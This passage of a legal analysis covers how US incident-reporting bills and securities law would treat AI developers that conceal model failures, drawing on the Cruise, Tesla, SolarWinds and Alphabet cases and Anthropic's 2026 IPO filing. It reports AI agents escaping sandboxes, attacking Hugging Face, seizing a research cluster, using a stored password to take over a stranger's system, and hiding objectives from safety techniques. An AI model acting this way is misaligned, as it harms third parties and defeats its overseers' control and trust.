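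Commerce would have 48 hours to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about any report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, and 30 days to tell them about a supplemental report. Read literally, the bill sets no deadline for telling them about a first report that involves no such risk, which may be a drafting mistake.

The maximum civil penalty is $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A report 30 days late could therefore cost $60 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

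Moran said the bill would give the government the information it needs to act quickly, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that it has one sponsor and no amendments and was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### The FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's request

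Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte (2026), the bill combines incident reporting with independent audits and risk-management frameworks, and would replace a patchwork of rules with a uniform national standard.

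The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* says the FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, and that three of its four reporting triggers require no harm. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the same committee as Moran's bill. Neither bill had become law by the end of November.

On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory AI safety rules before adjourning. The company wanted clear incident-reporting rules, compulsory monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and prompt written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The notice requirement would cover most of the 2026 escapes, including many that harmed nobody.

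Stanciuc cautions that a company asking to be regulated usually wants a particular kind of regulation. OpenAI had already paid for much of what it proposed, while a smaller rival might struggle to afford it. Even so, OpenAI's own conduct that summer would have repeatedly triggered the duty it proposed. Congress has not enacted the proposal.

### What would change if reports became compulsory

A company that knowingly lies in a voluntary report to a federal agency can already face prosecution under section 1001. A reporting law would make more difference to companies that say nothing, report late or leave things out.

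| What the developer does | Federal position now | Under Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about an escape | Usually lawful | Up to $2 million a day |
| Reports it a month late | Usually lawful | Up to about $60 million |
| Reports true facts but leaves out the worst | Often lawful, unless the omission makes the report false | Civil penalty |
| Makes an honest mistake | Not a crime | Must supply new material information; Commerce weighs culpability in any penalty |
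| Knowingly lies | A crime if the lie is material | Civil penalty, but a criminal case against the company is less certain |

Moran's bill might make it harder to prosecute a company for lying. To encourage candour, it bars the use of a report in any civil or criminal action against the developer that submitted it. Commerce could still use the report to enforce the reporting duty itself, but a charge under section 1001 would be a separate action, and its main evidence would be the report. The federal law that gives witnesses immunity for compelled testimony avoids this problem with an explicit exception for perjury and false statements. Moran's bill has no such exception. A court might be reluctant to read it as protecting liars, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a one-sentence exception for false statements.

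The bar protects only the developer, so prosecutors could apparently still use the report against an executive who falsified it. They could also pursue the company over the underlying incident if they got their evidence independently.

A compulsory system would also let the government reject a poor report. Commerce could demand missing records, inspect files and question people under oath. Fischer and Presta report that the EU's AI Office has already used its own powers this way, judging OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack insufficient and opening an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

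Moran's bill would not solve late detection, because its seven-day deadline also starts when the developer learns of the incident. Victims might not benefit either, because the bill exempts reports to Commerce from public-records laws and does not require the developer to tell anyone whose systems its model has entered, though another law might. The voluntary guidance does ask developers to contact affected parties.

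## How securities law treats an undisclosed AI failure

Congress has long forbidden companies to mislead people who buy and sell their shares, but it has not required AI developers to report incidents. Investors usually sue under Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule covers private sales of shares in a start-up as well as trading on a stock exchange. It lets investors recover losses on their shares but does not compensate people harmed by an AI system.

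### What investors have to prove

Rule 10b-5 bans untrue statements of material fact. It also bans leaving out a material fact if this makes something else the company said misleading. Suppose a listed AI developer tells investors that none of its models has ever left a sandbox, although one escaped last month. In a 2025 ruling on Cruise, reproduced in FindLaw's *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, Judge Shalina Kumar listed the elements that investors in such a case have to establish:

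1. The statement was false or misleading about a material fact.
2. The speaker had scienter, meaning intent to deceive or a high degree of recklessness.
3. The statement was connected with the purchase or sale of shares.
4. The investors relied on it.
5. They lost money.
6. The falsehood caused the loss, usually because the share price fell when the truth came out.

Scienter is often the hardest element to establish early in a case. Under a 1995 statute, investors must describe facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter, which the Supreme Court has read to mean an inference at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. The same statute usually prevents investors from demanding the company's documents until a judge has ruled that their complaint is sufficient. Until then, they have to rely on news stories, former employees and the company's own publications to work out what executives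 knew.

Reliance is much easier to prove because courts presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects all important public information, including false information. An investor who paid the market price is therefore treated as having relied on the false statement, even without reading it. In *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court kept this presumption but let companies rebut it with evidence that the statement did not affect the price.

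Tesla's customers had no such help. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, stopped Californian owners from suing Tesla as a class. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the judges found no proof that all the owners had seen the same statement on Tesla's website.

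The SEC can also sue under Rule 10b-5, and it does not have to prove reliance or loss. Some of the other statutes it enforces require only negligence.

### When an uncertain event is material

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The company, Basic, had denied three times that it was negotiating a merger when it was. Shareholders who had sold before the merger announcement sued because they had missed the higher price.

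Merger talks often fail, so the court needed a test for events that might never happen. It chose to balance the probability of the event against its magnitude, given everything else the company does. In its simplest form, the test is a multiplication:

expected effect = probability × magnitude

If there is a 5 per cent chance that regulators will make a developer withdraw its main model, and the withdrawal would destroy 40 per cent of the company's value, the expected loss is 0.05 × 40, or 2 per cent of its value. A crashed test server that the company has to rebuild might cost it 0.001 per cent, so an investor would care far more about the withdrawal, even though it is unlikely. But the court set no numerical threshold for materiality, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how often an escaped model leads to a disaster.

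Basic argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides have agreed on price and structure. The court rejected this, partly because investors can understand that a deal may fall through. An AI developer would have similar trouble arguing that an escape was immaterial until its engineers had found the cause.

But the court held that a false denial does not make a trivial fact material. If a developer denied that one of its agents had crashed a test server, and it had lost an afternoon's work to the crash, the lie would not be securities fraud. The same lie could still be a crime under section 1519 if the developer put it in a record to obstruct a federal investigation.

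### Silence and half-truths

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil. In 2016 a United Nations agency decided that from 2020 ships' fuel could contain far less sulphur than the oil Macquarie stored. Macquarie did not discuss the cap with investors. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell 41 per cent. An SEC rule requires companies to discuss known trends that are likely to affect their income, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that investors could not sue under Rule 10b-5 for silence alone.

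The court distinguished a pure omission from a half-truth, a true statement that leaves out something critical. Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference by comparing a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert.

An AI developer that has never mentioned containment to investors usually doesn't have to tell them that a model escaped. But if a model escapes and the developer writes a month later that it tests new models in isolated environments, without mentioning the escape, that statement is a half-truth. Section 11 of the Securities Act is stricter and covers some omissions from the documents a company files to sell shares to the public.

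Listed companies cannot stay silent altogether, though, because their annual reports must describe the main risks to the business. Any of these descriptions can become a half-truth when the risk materialises.

### Warning of a risk that has already happened

In March 2018, Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside app developers for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators' attention, and Google fixed the bug without announcing it. In April and July, its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that the risks it had already described, which included privacy and security failures, had not materially changed.

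In 2021, the Ninth Circuit let investors sue over those two filings. It held that a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened. The bug remained material even after Google fixed it, because Google's business depends on its users' trust. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

Facebook lost a similar argument in the Ninth Circuit in 2023. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, which could harm its business. It already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained such data. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to its business, which had not yet happened. The court ruled that the warning could still mislead, because investors would have thought that the misuse itself was hypothetical.

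The SEC has used the same reasoning. Facebook paid the agency $100 million in 2019 over its warnings about data misuse. In 2024 Unisys, an IT company, paid $4 million after describing cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk even though it knew hackers had already stolen gigabytes of its data.

Other courts are more forgiving. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan and three other states, upheld the dismissal of a suit over contaminated chicken at KFC's suppliers in China. It reasoned that investors read risk warnings as statements about the future and would infer little from them about the present. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal in 2024 but dismissed it without ruling, so the courts still disagree. A developer whose filing warns that its agents "could" escape, after several already have, would face more risk from a lawsuit in California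 than in Michigan. In either state, investors would still have to show that the escapes were material.

### Safety claims too vague to sue on

Courts dismiss securities claims over very general statements, which lawyers call puffery, as they do under consumer law. In the Alphabet case, the Ninth Circuit rejected most of the claims about the company's broad commitments to privacy.

A reference to evidence can turn a vague statement into a factual claim. In 2005 the Sixth Circuit let investors sue Bridgestone for saying that "objective data" supported its belief that its tyres were safe, but not for calling them the best in the world. By that reasoning, "our models are safe" is probably puffery, while "our tests found no unauthorised internet access" is a claim investors can check against the test results.

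A broad claim can also be riskier when the company knows facts that undercut it. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing said the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, an internal review had already concluded that MCAS posed a safety problem, and Boeing was redesigning it. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the SEC's case, without admitting or denying the findings. If the case had gone to court, Boeing could have argued that the statement was too general to create liability.

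Opinions and predictions have separate protection. An opinion can be false if the speaker does not believe it, and can mislead if it omits important facts about its basis. The 1995 statute protects many predictions by listed companies, especially if the company warned investors of specific reasons the predictions might not come true.

### The four-business-day rule for cybersecurity incidents

Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K has required listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents within four business days. Companies must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, as Merken and Scarcella explain.

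The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information on them. When it adopted the rule, the SEC said that an accident can qualify. An AI agent could therefore cause a reportable incident without a hacker.

However, Item 1.05 covers only incidents that endanger the reporting company's own systems. If a listed developer's agents attacked Hugging Face as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the attack would be "conducted through" the developer's systems but would mainly endanger someone else's. The agents' later takeover of a research cluster fits the definition much better, because they gained control of the developer's own computers. Item 1.05 does not apply when a company's model gives dangerous medical advice or files false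 police tips, because neither endangers the company's systems.

A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. If engineers discover a break-in on a Monday and executives decide on the Thursday of the following week that it is material, the filing is due the Wednesday after that. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay", but the SEC has set no deadline for that decision. A company can delay filing if the U.S. Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

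If the company does not yet know the full impact, it has to say so and amend the filing later. Missing the deadline breaks an SEC rule, but under an exemption, the failure to file is not itself a breach of Rule 10b-5. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 would also need to show a misleading statement.

### A damages example

Damages under Rule 10b-5 depend on how much the falsehood inflated the share price, and on how many shares investors bought while it did:

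damages = inflation per share × shares bought during the concealment and still held when the truth came out

Suppose an AI developer has 500 million shares trading at $100. On 1 March it falsely tells investors that its agents have never broken into an outside system. On 1 June a newspaper reveals that they have, and the price falls to $88. An expert attributes $2 of the $12 fall to a market-wide drop and $3 to weak sales figures published the same morning. The remaining $7 is the amount by which the false statement inflated the share price, assuming the inflation was constant throughout the three months.

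Investors bought 40 million shares between 1 March and 1 June and sold 10 million of them before the truth came out. Damages are $7 for each of the remaining 30 million shares, or $210 million. The 10 million are excluded because the investors who overpaid for them also sold them at an inflated price. Open Casebook's *Basic Inc. et al. v. Levinson et al* quotes the Supreme Court's 2005 ruling that an inflated purchase price is not in itself a loss.

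Investors who bought before 1 March get nothing either, although their shares also lost $7 each. The revelation reduced the company's value by $3.5 billion, of which investors can recover only 6 per cent.

A quick recovery in the share price would reduce the damages further. The 1995 statute generally caps an investor's damages at the difference between the purchase price and the average price in the 90 days after the truth comes out. If the price averaged $97 over that period, and every investor had paid $100 and kept their shares, damages would be at most $3 a share, or $90 million.

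A company that corrects a false statement within a week faces much less liability than one that waits three months, because fewer people buy its stock at the inflated price. Companies that have said something false therefore have a financial reason to disclose early.

### The shareholder suit over GM and Cruise

GM's investors claim that Cruise overstated its cars' abilities and that it concealed what one of them did to a pedestrian in October 2023. Judge Kumar's March 2025 ruling treated the two kinds of claim very differently.

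| Statement challenged | Ruling |
|---|---|
| The cars were "fully driverless" | Dismissed. Investors would have understood this to mean that no driver sat in the car, which was true. |
| The cars drove with "the human out of the loop" | Plausibly false, but dismissed because investors had not shown that the executive who said it, Dan Ammann, knew better. |
| The cars had "Level 4" autonomy | Allowed against Cruise, Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer. Dismissed against GM. |
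| The cars were safer than human drivers | Dismissed. The complaint had no comparable figures for human drivers. |
| Cruise needed no more research to run a commercial service | Allowed, because the defendants had objected too late. |
| The car stopped after hitting the pedestrian | Allowed against Cruise and Vogt. |

The defendants did not dispute that the statements about the crash were misleading. The meaning of "Level 4" was harder to decide, because Kumar had to interpret a technical standard and consider whether the cars met it if remote staff directed their driving 2 to 4 per cent of the time.

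Cruise argued that its press statements had nothing to do with trading in GM's shares. Kumar disagreed, because analysts valuing GM would have read the statements. Investors had at one point valued Cruise at $30 billion, more than half of GM's market value during the period covered by the suit. A statement to a newspaper can therefore be securities fraud even if it doesn't mention shares.

The scienter rulings depended on what each executive had been told. Vogt and the chief operating officer received monthly reports on how often remote staff intervened, and briefings on the most serious safety risks. According to former employees, Vogt also got a call almost every night about cars that staff had to retrieve. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board and received quarterly updates, but the investors could not show that those updates included the facts that made "Level 4" false.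 As with criminal liability, executives are less likely to be held liable if their subordinates don't pass bad news on to them.

The best evidence about the crash statements came from Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise had published. According to the report, Vogt had insisted on approving any video or media statement. Without the report, the investors would have had to prove what Vogt knew that morning with no access to Cruise's documents. The deferred prosecution agreement came later, and according to Law360's *Shamoon,et al v. General Motors Company et al*, GM and Cruise told the court in November 2024 that the agreement did not help the investors.

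Cruise also argued that the truth had been public since 6 October, when *Forbes* reported a politician's allegation about the dragging. Kumar rejected this argument because Cruise had not confirmed the allegation and had told the magazine that it had shared all pertinent information with regulators. Cruise first publicly acknowledged the dragging on 24 October.

GM's shares fell by about 2.3, 4.8 and 3 per cent after three disclosures that autumn. The investors still have to show how much of these declines the falsehoods caused. On 24 October the DMV also suspended Cruise's permits, and GM withdrew its profit forecast because of a strike.

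Part of Kumar's reasoning on causation looks weak. When Cruise announced its recall, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The ruling converts that estimate to between 82 and 820 such collisions a day, which would be true only if Cruise drove roughly as many miles as all American drivers combined. In April 2023, Cruise had just passed a million driverless miles in San Francisco. The estimate does not show that its cars failed often, although the investors have other evidence that they did.

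The claim about the crash is easier to prove than the claims about the technology's capabilities, but it is probably worth much less. Cruise's false account of the crash lasted about three weeks, so it could have misled only people who bought GM shares in that time. The claims about the technology cover purchases from February 2021 onwards.

Kumar reconsidered her ruling and dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives, according to Law360's *GM Execs Ditch Investors' Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit*. Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers, explains that the investors had agreed to sue each defendant only over its own statements, and GM had not made the statements about a commercial service. In May 2026 the investors asked for permission to sue Cruise as a class. Cruise opposed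 this, arguing that the lead investors had no standing, according to Law360's *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit*.

### The Tesla self-driving suits

Tesla's investors alleged that between 2019 and 2023 the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, misled them about its self-driving technology. In September 2024 a federal judge in California found that most of the statements were protected predictions, too general to sue over, or not false when Musk or Tesla made them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024).

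In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the investors' suit. The investors read Musk's safety claims as meaning that Tesla's software drove more safely than people do. The judges thought he had compared a driver using the software with a driver without it, because Tesla said the software needed "a fully attentive driver". Musk had also called it "capable of zero intervention drives", but had said he still had to intervene himself. At least four of his eight statements about when full autonomy would arrive were opinions, and the investors had not shown that he disbelieved them.

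The investors had some evidence that Tesla was telling California's DMV something different. In letters from late 2020 and March 2021, Tesla was less confident about achieving full autonomy by the end of the year. The court said the letters came too late to prove Musk's earlier statements false and concerned only one feature, for driving on city streets. It also did not infer fraud from Musk's large share sales, because he had sold after bad news came out and needed money to buy Twitter.

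Tesla's warnings to investors helped it because they described a real uncertainty about the future, that development might take longer than planned. Alphabet was hurt by its warnings because it listed privacy failures among its possible risks after it had already found one.

In January 2026, the panel refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026). The decision is not binding precedent, but Tesla is relying on it in Texas, where another investor, Denise Morand, sued in August 2025. CFO Dive reports that her complaint accuses Tesla of hiding "significant risk" in its self-driving technology from people who bought shares between April 2023 and June 2025. In April 2026, Tesla asked the court to dismiss what it called "nearly identical allegations", according to Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al*.

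The Ninth Circuit's decision concerns Musk's claims about what the software could do and when it would improve. It does not settle whether Tesla's investors could sue over a particular crash the company had hidden.

### SEC v. SolarWinds

The SEC's case against SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, involved something closer to a concealed failure. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in its software updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed them before the company found out in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, for fraud.

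In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, including the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts, which he considered puffery. He let the SEC proceed over a security statement on the company's website, which said that SolarWinds enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to its systems. Internal documents suggested that it did neither consistently.

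Engelmayer also rejected the SEC's challenge to the company's first announcement of the hack, which SolarWinds made two days after learning of the malicious code. The announcement said that the flaw could "potentially" let attackers into customers' servers, although the company knew that some attackers had already used it. Engelmayer found that the announcement, read as a whole, made the seriousness of the hack clear. The shares fell more than 16 per cent that day. A company that reports quickly and words one sentence imperfectly therefore faces less legal risk than the Alphabet and Facebook rulings might suggest, at least if the rest of the report is frank.

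The SEC also tried to punish SolarWinds for the weak security itself, under a law on internal accounting controls. Engelmayer held that this law covers financial accounting, not cybersecurity generally. If other courts agree, the SEC could not use that law to punish an AI developer for a badly built sandbox.

In November 2025 the SEC dropped what remained of the case and cannot bring it again. Neither SolarWinds nor Brown paid a penalty. The SEC said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases, so companies still cannot be sure how it will treat a false security statement. SolarWinds had settled a separate shareholder suit for $26 million in 2022.

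### The SEC's cases on exaggerated AI claims

The SEC's cases about AI itself have mostly concerned products that could not do what the company claimed.

| Company | What it claimed | What the SEC alleged or found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had not built this capability | $225,000 penalty, March 2024 |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty, March 2024 |
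| Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company | Its AI took drive-through orders without human staff | Most orders needed human help, and its early units used another company's technology | Order to stop, but no fine, January 2025 |
| Nate, a shopping app | Its AI completed online purchases automatically | Contractors made the purchases by hand | Civil and criminal fraud charges against its founder, April 2025 |

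The SEC did not have to prove intent against the first three companies because it used laws that cover negligent statements. All three settled. Presto avoided a fine partly because it had cooperated and was short of money. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, faced more serious charges because prosecutors alleged he had knowingly deceived investors, who put more than $42 million into the company.

None of these cases involved an accident or an escape. The SEC proves that a claim is exaggerated by comparing the product with its advertising, which it can do at any time. A concealed failure is harder to find because the product can still do what was advertised. For example, OpenAI's agents were extremely capable when they broke into Hugging Face, so a claim that they were good at hacking would have been true.

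### Turning corporate harm into securities fraud

Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, has popularised the argument that "everything is securities fraud". A company says it manages its risks responsibly, something terrible happens, and the share price falls. Shareholders then sue over the statement, even though other people suffered the real harm. Companies have faced securities suits over plane crashes, data breaches and SeaWorld's treatment of killer whales.

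Shareholders are also treating injuries that AI causes to artists and other members of the public as losses of their own. A suit described in Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* accuses Alphabet's directors of letting the company mislead the public and train its models unlawfully on creative works, images and voiceprints. It is a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf, and it does not depend on the elements of Rule 10b-5 alone.

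Large AI companies are especially exposed to securities claims because damages grow with a company's market value. If a false statement inflated the share price of a $1 trillion company by 1 per cent, it would add $10 billion to the company's market value. Investors who bought 6 per cent of the shares during the concealment and still held them, as in the invented case, could claim $600 million, even if the AI failure injured nobody. That sum is 600 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

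Courts dismiss nearly half of securities class actions, and almost all of the rest settle for a fraction of the claimed losses. Even a regulator's finding of misconduct may not be enough to support investors' claims. In a case reported by Davis Polk, the Food and Drug Administration had found a drug company's marketing of a powerful opioid to be unbalanced. The Ninth Circuit held in August 2025 that this finding established neither a false statement to investors nor scienter.

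When a company does pay, part of the money comes from its current shareholders, and some of them are also victims. In the invented case, paying $210 million would cost the developer 42 cents for each of its 500 million shares. Suppose a pension fund held 10 million shares before the false statement and bought another 500,000 during the concealment. It would receive $3.5 million in damages, before legal fees, and lose about $4.4 million as a part-owner. GM owns Cruise, so GM's current shareholders may similarly end up paying its former ones.

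Insurance weakens the deterrent further. Companies buy policies that cover securities suits against their directors and executives. These policies typically exclude fraud only after a final court ruling that it occurred, and a settlement avoids that ruling. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of US public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves.

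Alphabet paid $350 million over Google+, about a thousandth of its 2024 revenue. The executives who decide what to disclose have more to fear from prosecutors and from the SEC, which can fine them personally and ask a court to bar them from running a listed company.

Shareholder suits can still change how a company is governed. In 2021 Boeing's directors settled a derivative suit over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million, which insurers paid in full. The settlement also required Boeing to appoint another director with aviation safety experience and to create an ombudsman for employees' safety concerns.

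## What frontier AI companies owe their investors

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering (IPO) ever. The offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. Investors who had bought Anthropic's shares privately could already sue it for fraud under Rule 10b-5. Since the listing, the company has also had to publish regular financial reports and follow the SEC's four-business-day rule on cybersecurity incidents. It also faces much stricter liability for the document it used to sell the shares.

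That document is the registration statement, which companies file with the SEC on Form S-1. It contains the prospectus, the part written for investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and the company amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November. Two days before the listing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still proposed a smaller sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78.

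### Liability without proof of intent

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 applies if a registration statement contained an untrue statement of material fact when it took effect. It also applies if the registration statement left out a material fact that SEC rules required, or that investors needed to avoid being misled. People who bought the shares generally don't have to prove scienter or show that they read the document. The issuer is liable even if everyone who worked on the document was honest and careful.

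Suppose a prospectus says that none of the company's models has ever entered an outside system. The staff searched the logs in good faith but missed a break-in, as Anthropic's first search did in July 2026. The company would not be liable for this honest mistake under Rule 10b-5, but it would be under Section 11 if the break-in was material. A developer with poor monitoring may not have to report an incident it never found, but it could still have to pay damages for it under Section 11.

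Careful wording reduces that risk. If the prospectus says only that the company "believes" there were no other break-ins, the statement falls under the protection for honest opinions that the Supreme Court described in a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare. The statement could still mislead if the company did not mention that its staff had searched only a tenth of the logs.

Buyers can also sue the directors, the executives who signed the registration statement, and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares). Unlike the issuer, these defendants can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document was true. They can usually rely on the parts that an expert, such as an auditor, has certified, unless they had reason to doubt those parts.

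Anthropic's filing listed 22 underwriters, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Each had a financial reason to question Anthropic about its incidents before the sale, while the first AI safety audits required by Illinois start only in 2028. But banks have little experience of checking a sandbox, and no court has decided what a reasonable investigation of one would involve.

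Companies also have less protection for their predictions under Section 11. The 1995 statute that protects many forecasts by listed companies does not cover IPOs, so Anthropic has to rely on an older, less certain rule from court decisions that specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading.

### What a fall in the share price would cost

Section 11 measures damages from the offer price:

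damages per share = price paid, up to the offer price − value when the investor sues

If the investor has already sold the shares, the sale price replaces the value.

Suppose that in June 2027 a newspaper reveals a serious break-in that Anthropic's registration statement had wrongly denied. The shares fall from $83 to $63 and are still at $63 when investors sue. Damages are $20 a share, or $19.6 billion if people entitled to sue still hold all 980 million shares. Anthropic can reduce this by proving that something else caused part of the fall. If it proves that a market-wide slump caused $8 of it, damages drop to $12 a share, or about $11.8 billion. Under Rule 10b-5, investors would instead have to prove which part of the fall the falsehood caused.

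People who bought on the exchange can sue too, but they have to trace their shares to the offering. This becomes difficult once employees and early investors start selling shares that were not part of it.

A rising share price can eliminate Section 11 damages. *Fortune* reported that Anthropic's shares stood at roughly $120 on 4 December, about 45 per cent above the offer price. They would have to fall by 31 per cent before there were any such damages. Someone who bought at $120 and saw the price drop to $90 would have to prove fraud to recover the $30 loss on each share.

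### What Anthropic told investors about its models

The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 covers past events and future dangers. The table draws on Almazora (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*; Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*; and Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

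| Subject | Described as having happened | Described as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Four models left their test environments and reached real systems | Models cause harm "independently and at scale", or escape Anthropic's controls during internal use |
| Measuring alignment | Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives | Anthropic becomes less able to measure how well aligned they are |
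| AI-run research | Models write a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and do more of its research | Progress outruns the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models |
| Training delays | Anthropic held off training its next base model for over a month while it improved protection against theft | Similar pauses delay revenue and help competitors |
| Legal claims | The FTC demanded information in October | People sue over harm by agents, and insurers cannot cover a catastrophe |

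Almazora reports that the escaped models' sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One model, stuck on an impossible task, used a stored password to take administrator control of a stranger's system, then changed settings and viewed one person's data. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight. Anthropic had published all four incidents by 9 September, although Almazora calls them previously undisclosed. Because the filing now includes an account of them, investors can sue over a material error in that account without proving intent.

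Including these events also protected Anthropic. If it had warned that models might operate "outside of our intended controls" without mentioning that four already had, it would have repeated Alphabet's mistake with Google+ of describing a failure that had already happened as only a possibility.

The warnings about agents are mostly about uncertain law. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes a draft filing that warns that customers and users might sue over what rogue agents did. The filing says it is unsettled whether an AI system is a product or a service, which matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable without negligence, while a service provider usually is not. Anthropic also told investors that its contracts might not protect it, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable'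 Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents In IPO Filing*. Contracts would not protect it from claims by a stranger whose system an agent attacked, since the stranger never signed one.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section of Anthropic's filing at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Length is weak evidence of candour, because each specific warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't told of the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the document plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary business matters.

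### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The threshold concerns whether AI has doubled the pace at which the company's models improve. Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed several times between August and November.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less confident. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, used one of Anthropic's indicators to calculate that progress was 1.97 times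 as fast.

On 2 November, Anthropic said in its first amendment to the S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Three days later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August report that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already, and found that the report had understated the acceleration.

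Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI. That does not prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, which counts only the acceleration caused by AI. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too.

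Chan and Huamani say Anthropic did not immediately comment on METR's findings. On 10 November, Anthropic said in its second amendment that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going.

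The August report was not part of the registration statement, so Section 11 does not cover it. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader who had also seen the private caveat would have been less sure, so the phrase looks something like a half-truth. Few outsiders could buy Anthropic's shares in August, so a securities claim over the report would face practical difficulties. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might fit better, although Anthropic could argue that it acted reasonably and in good faith.

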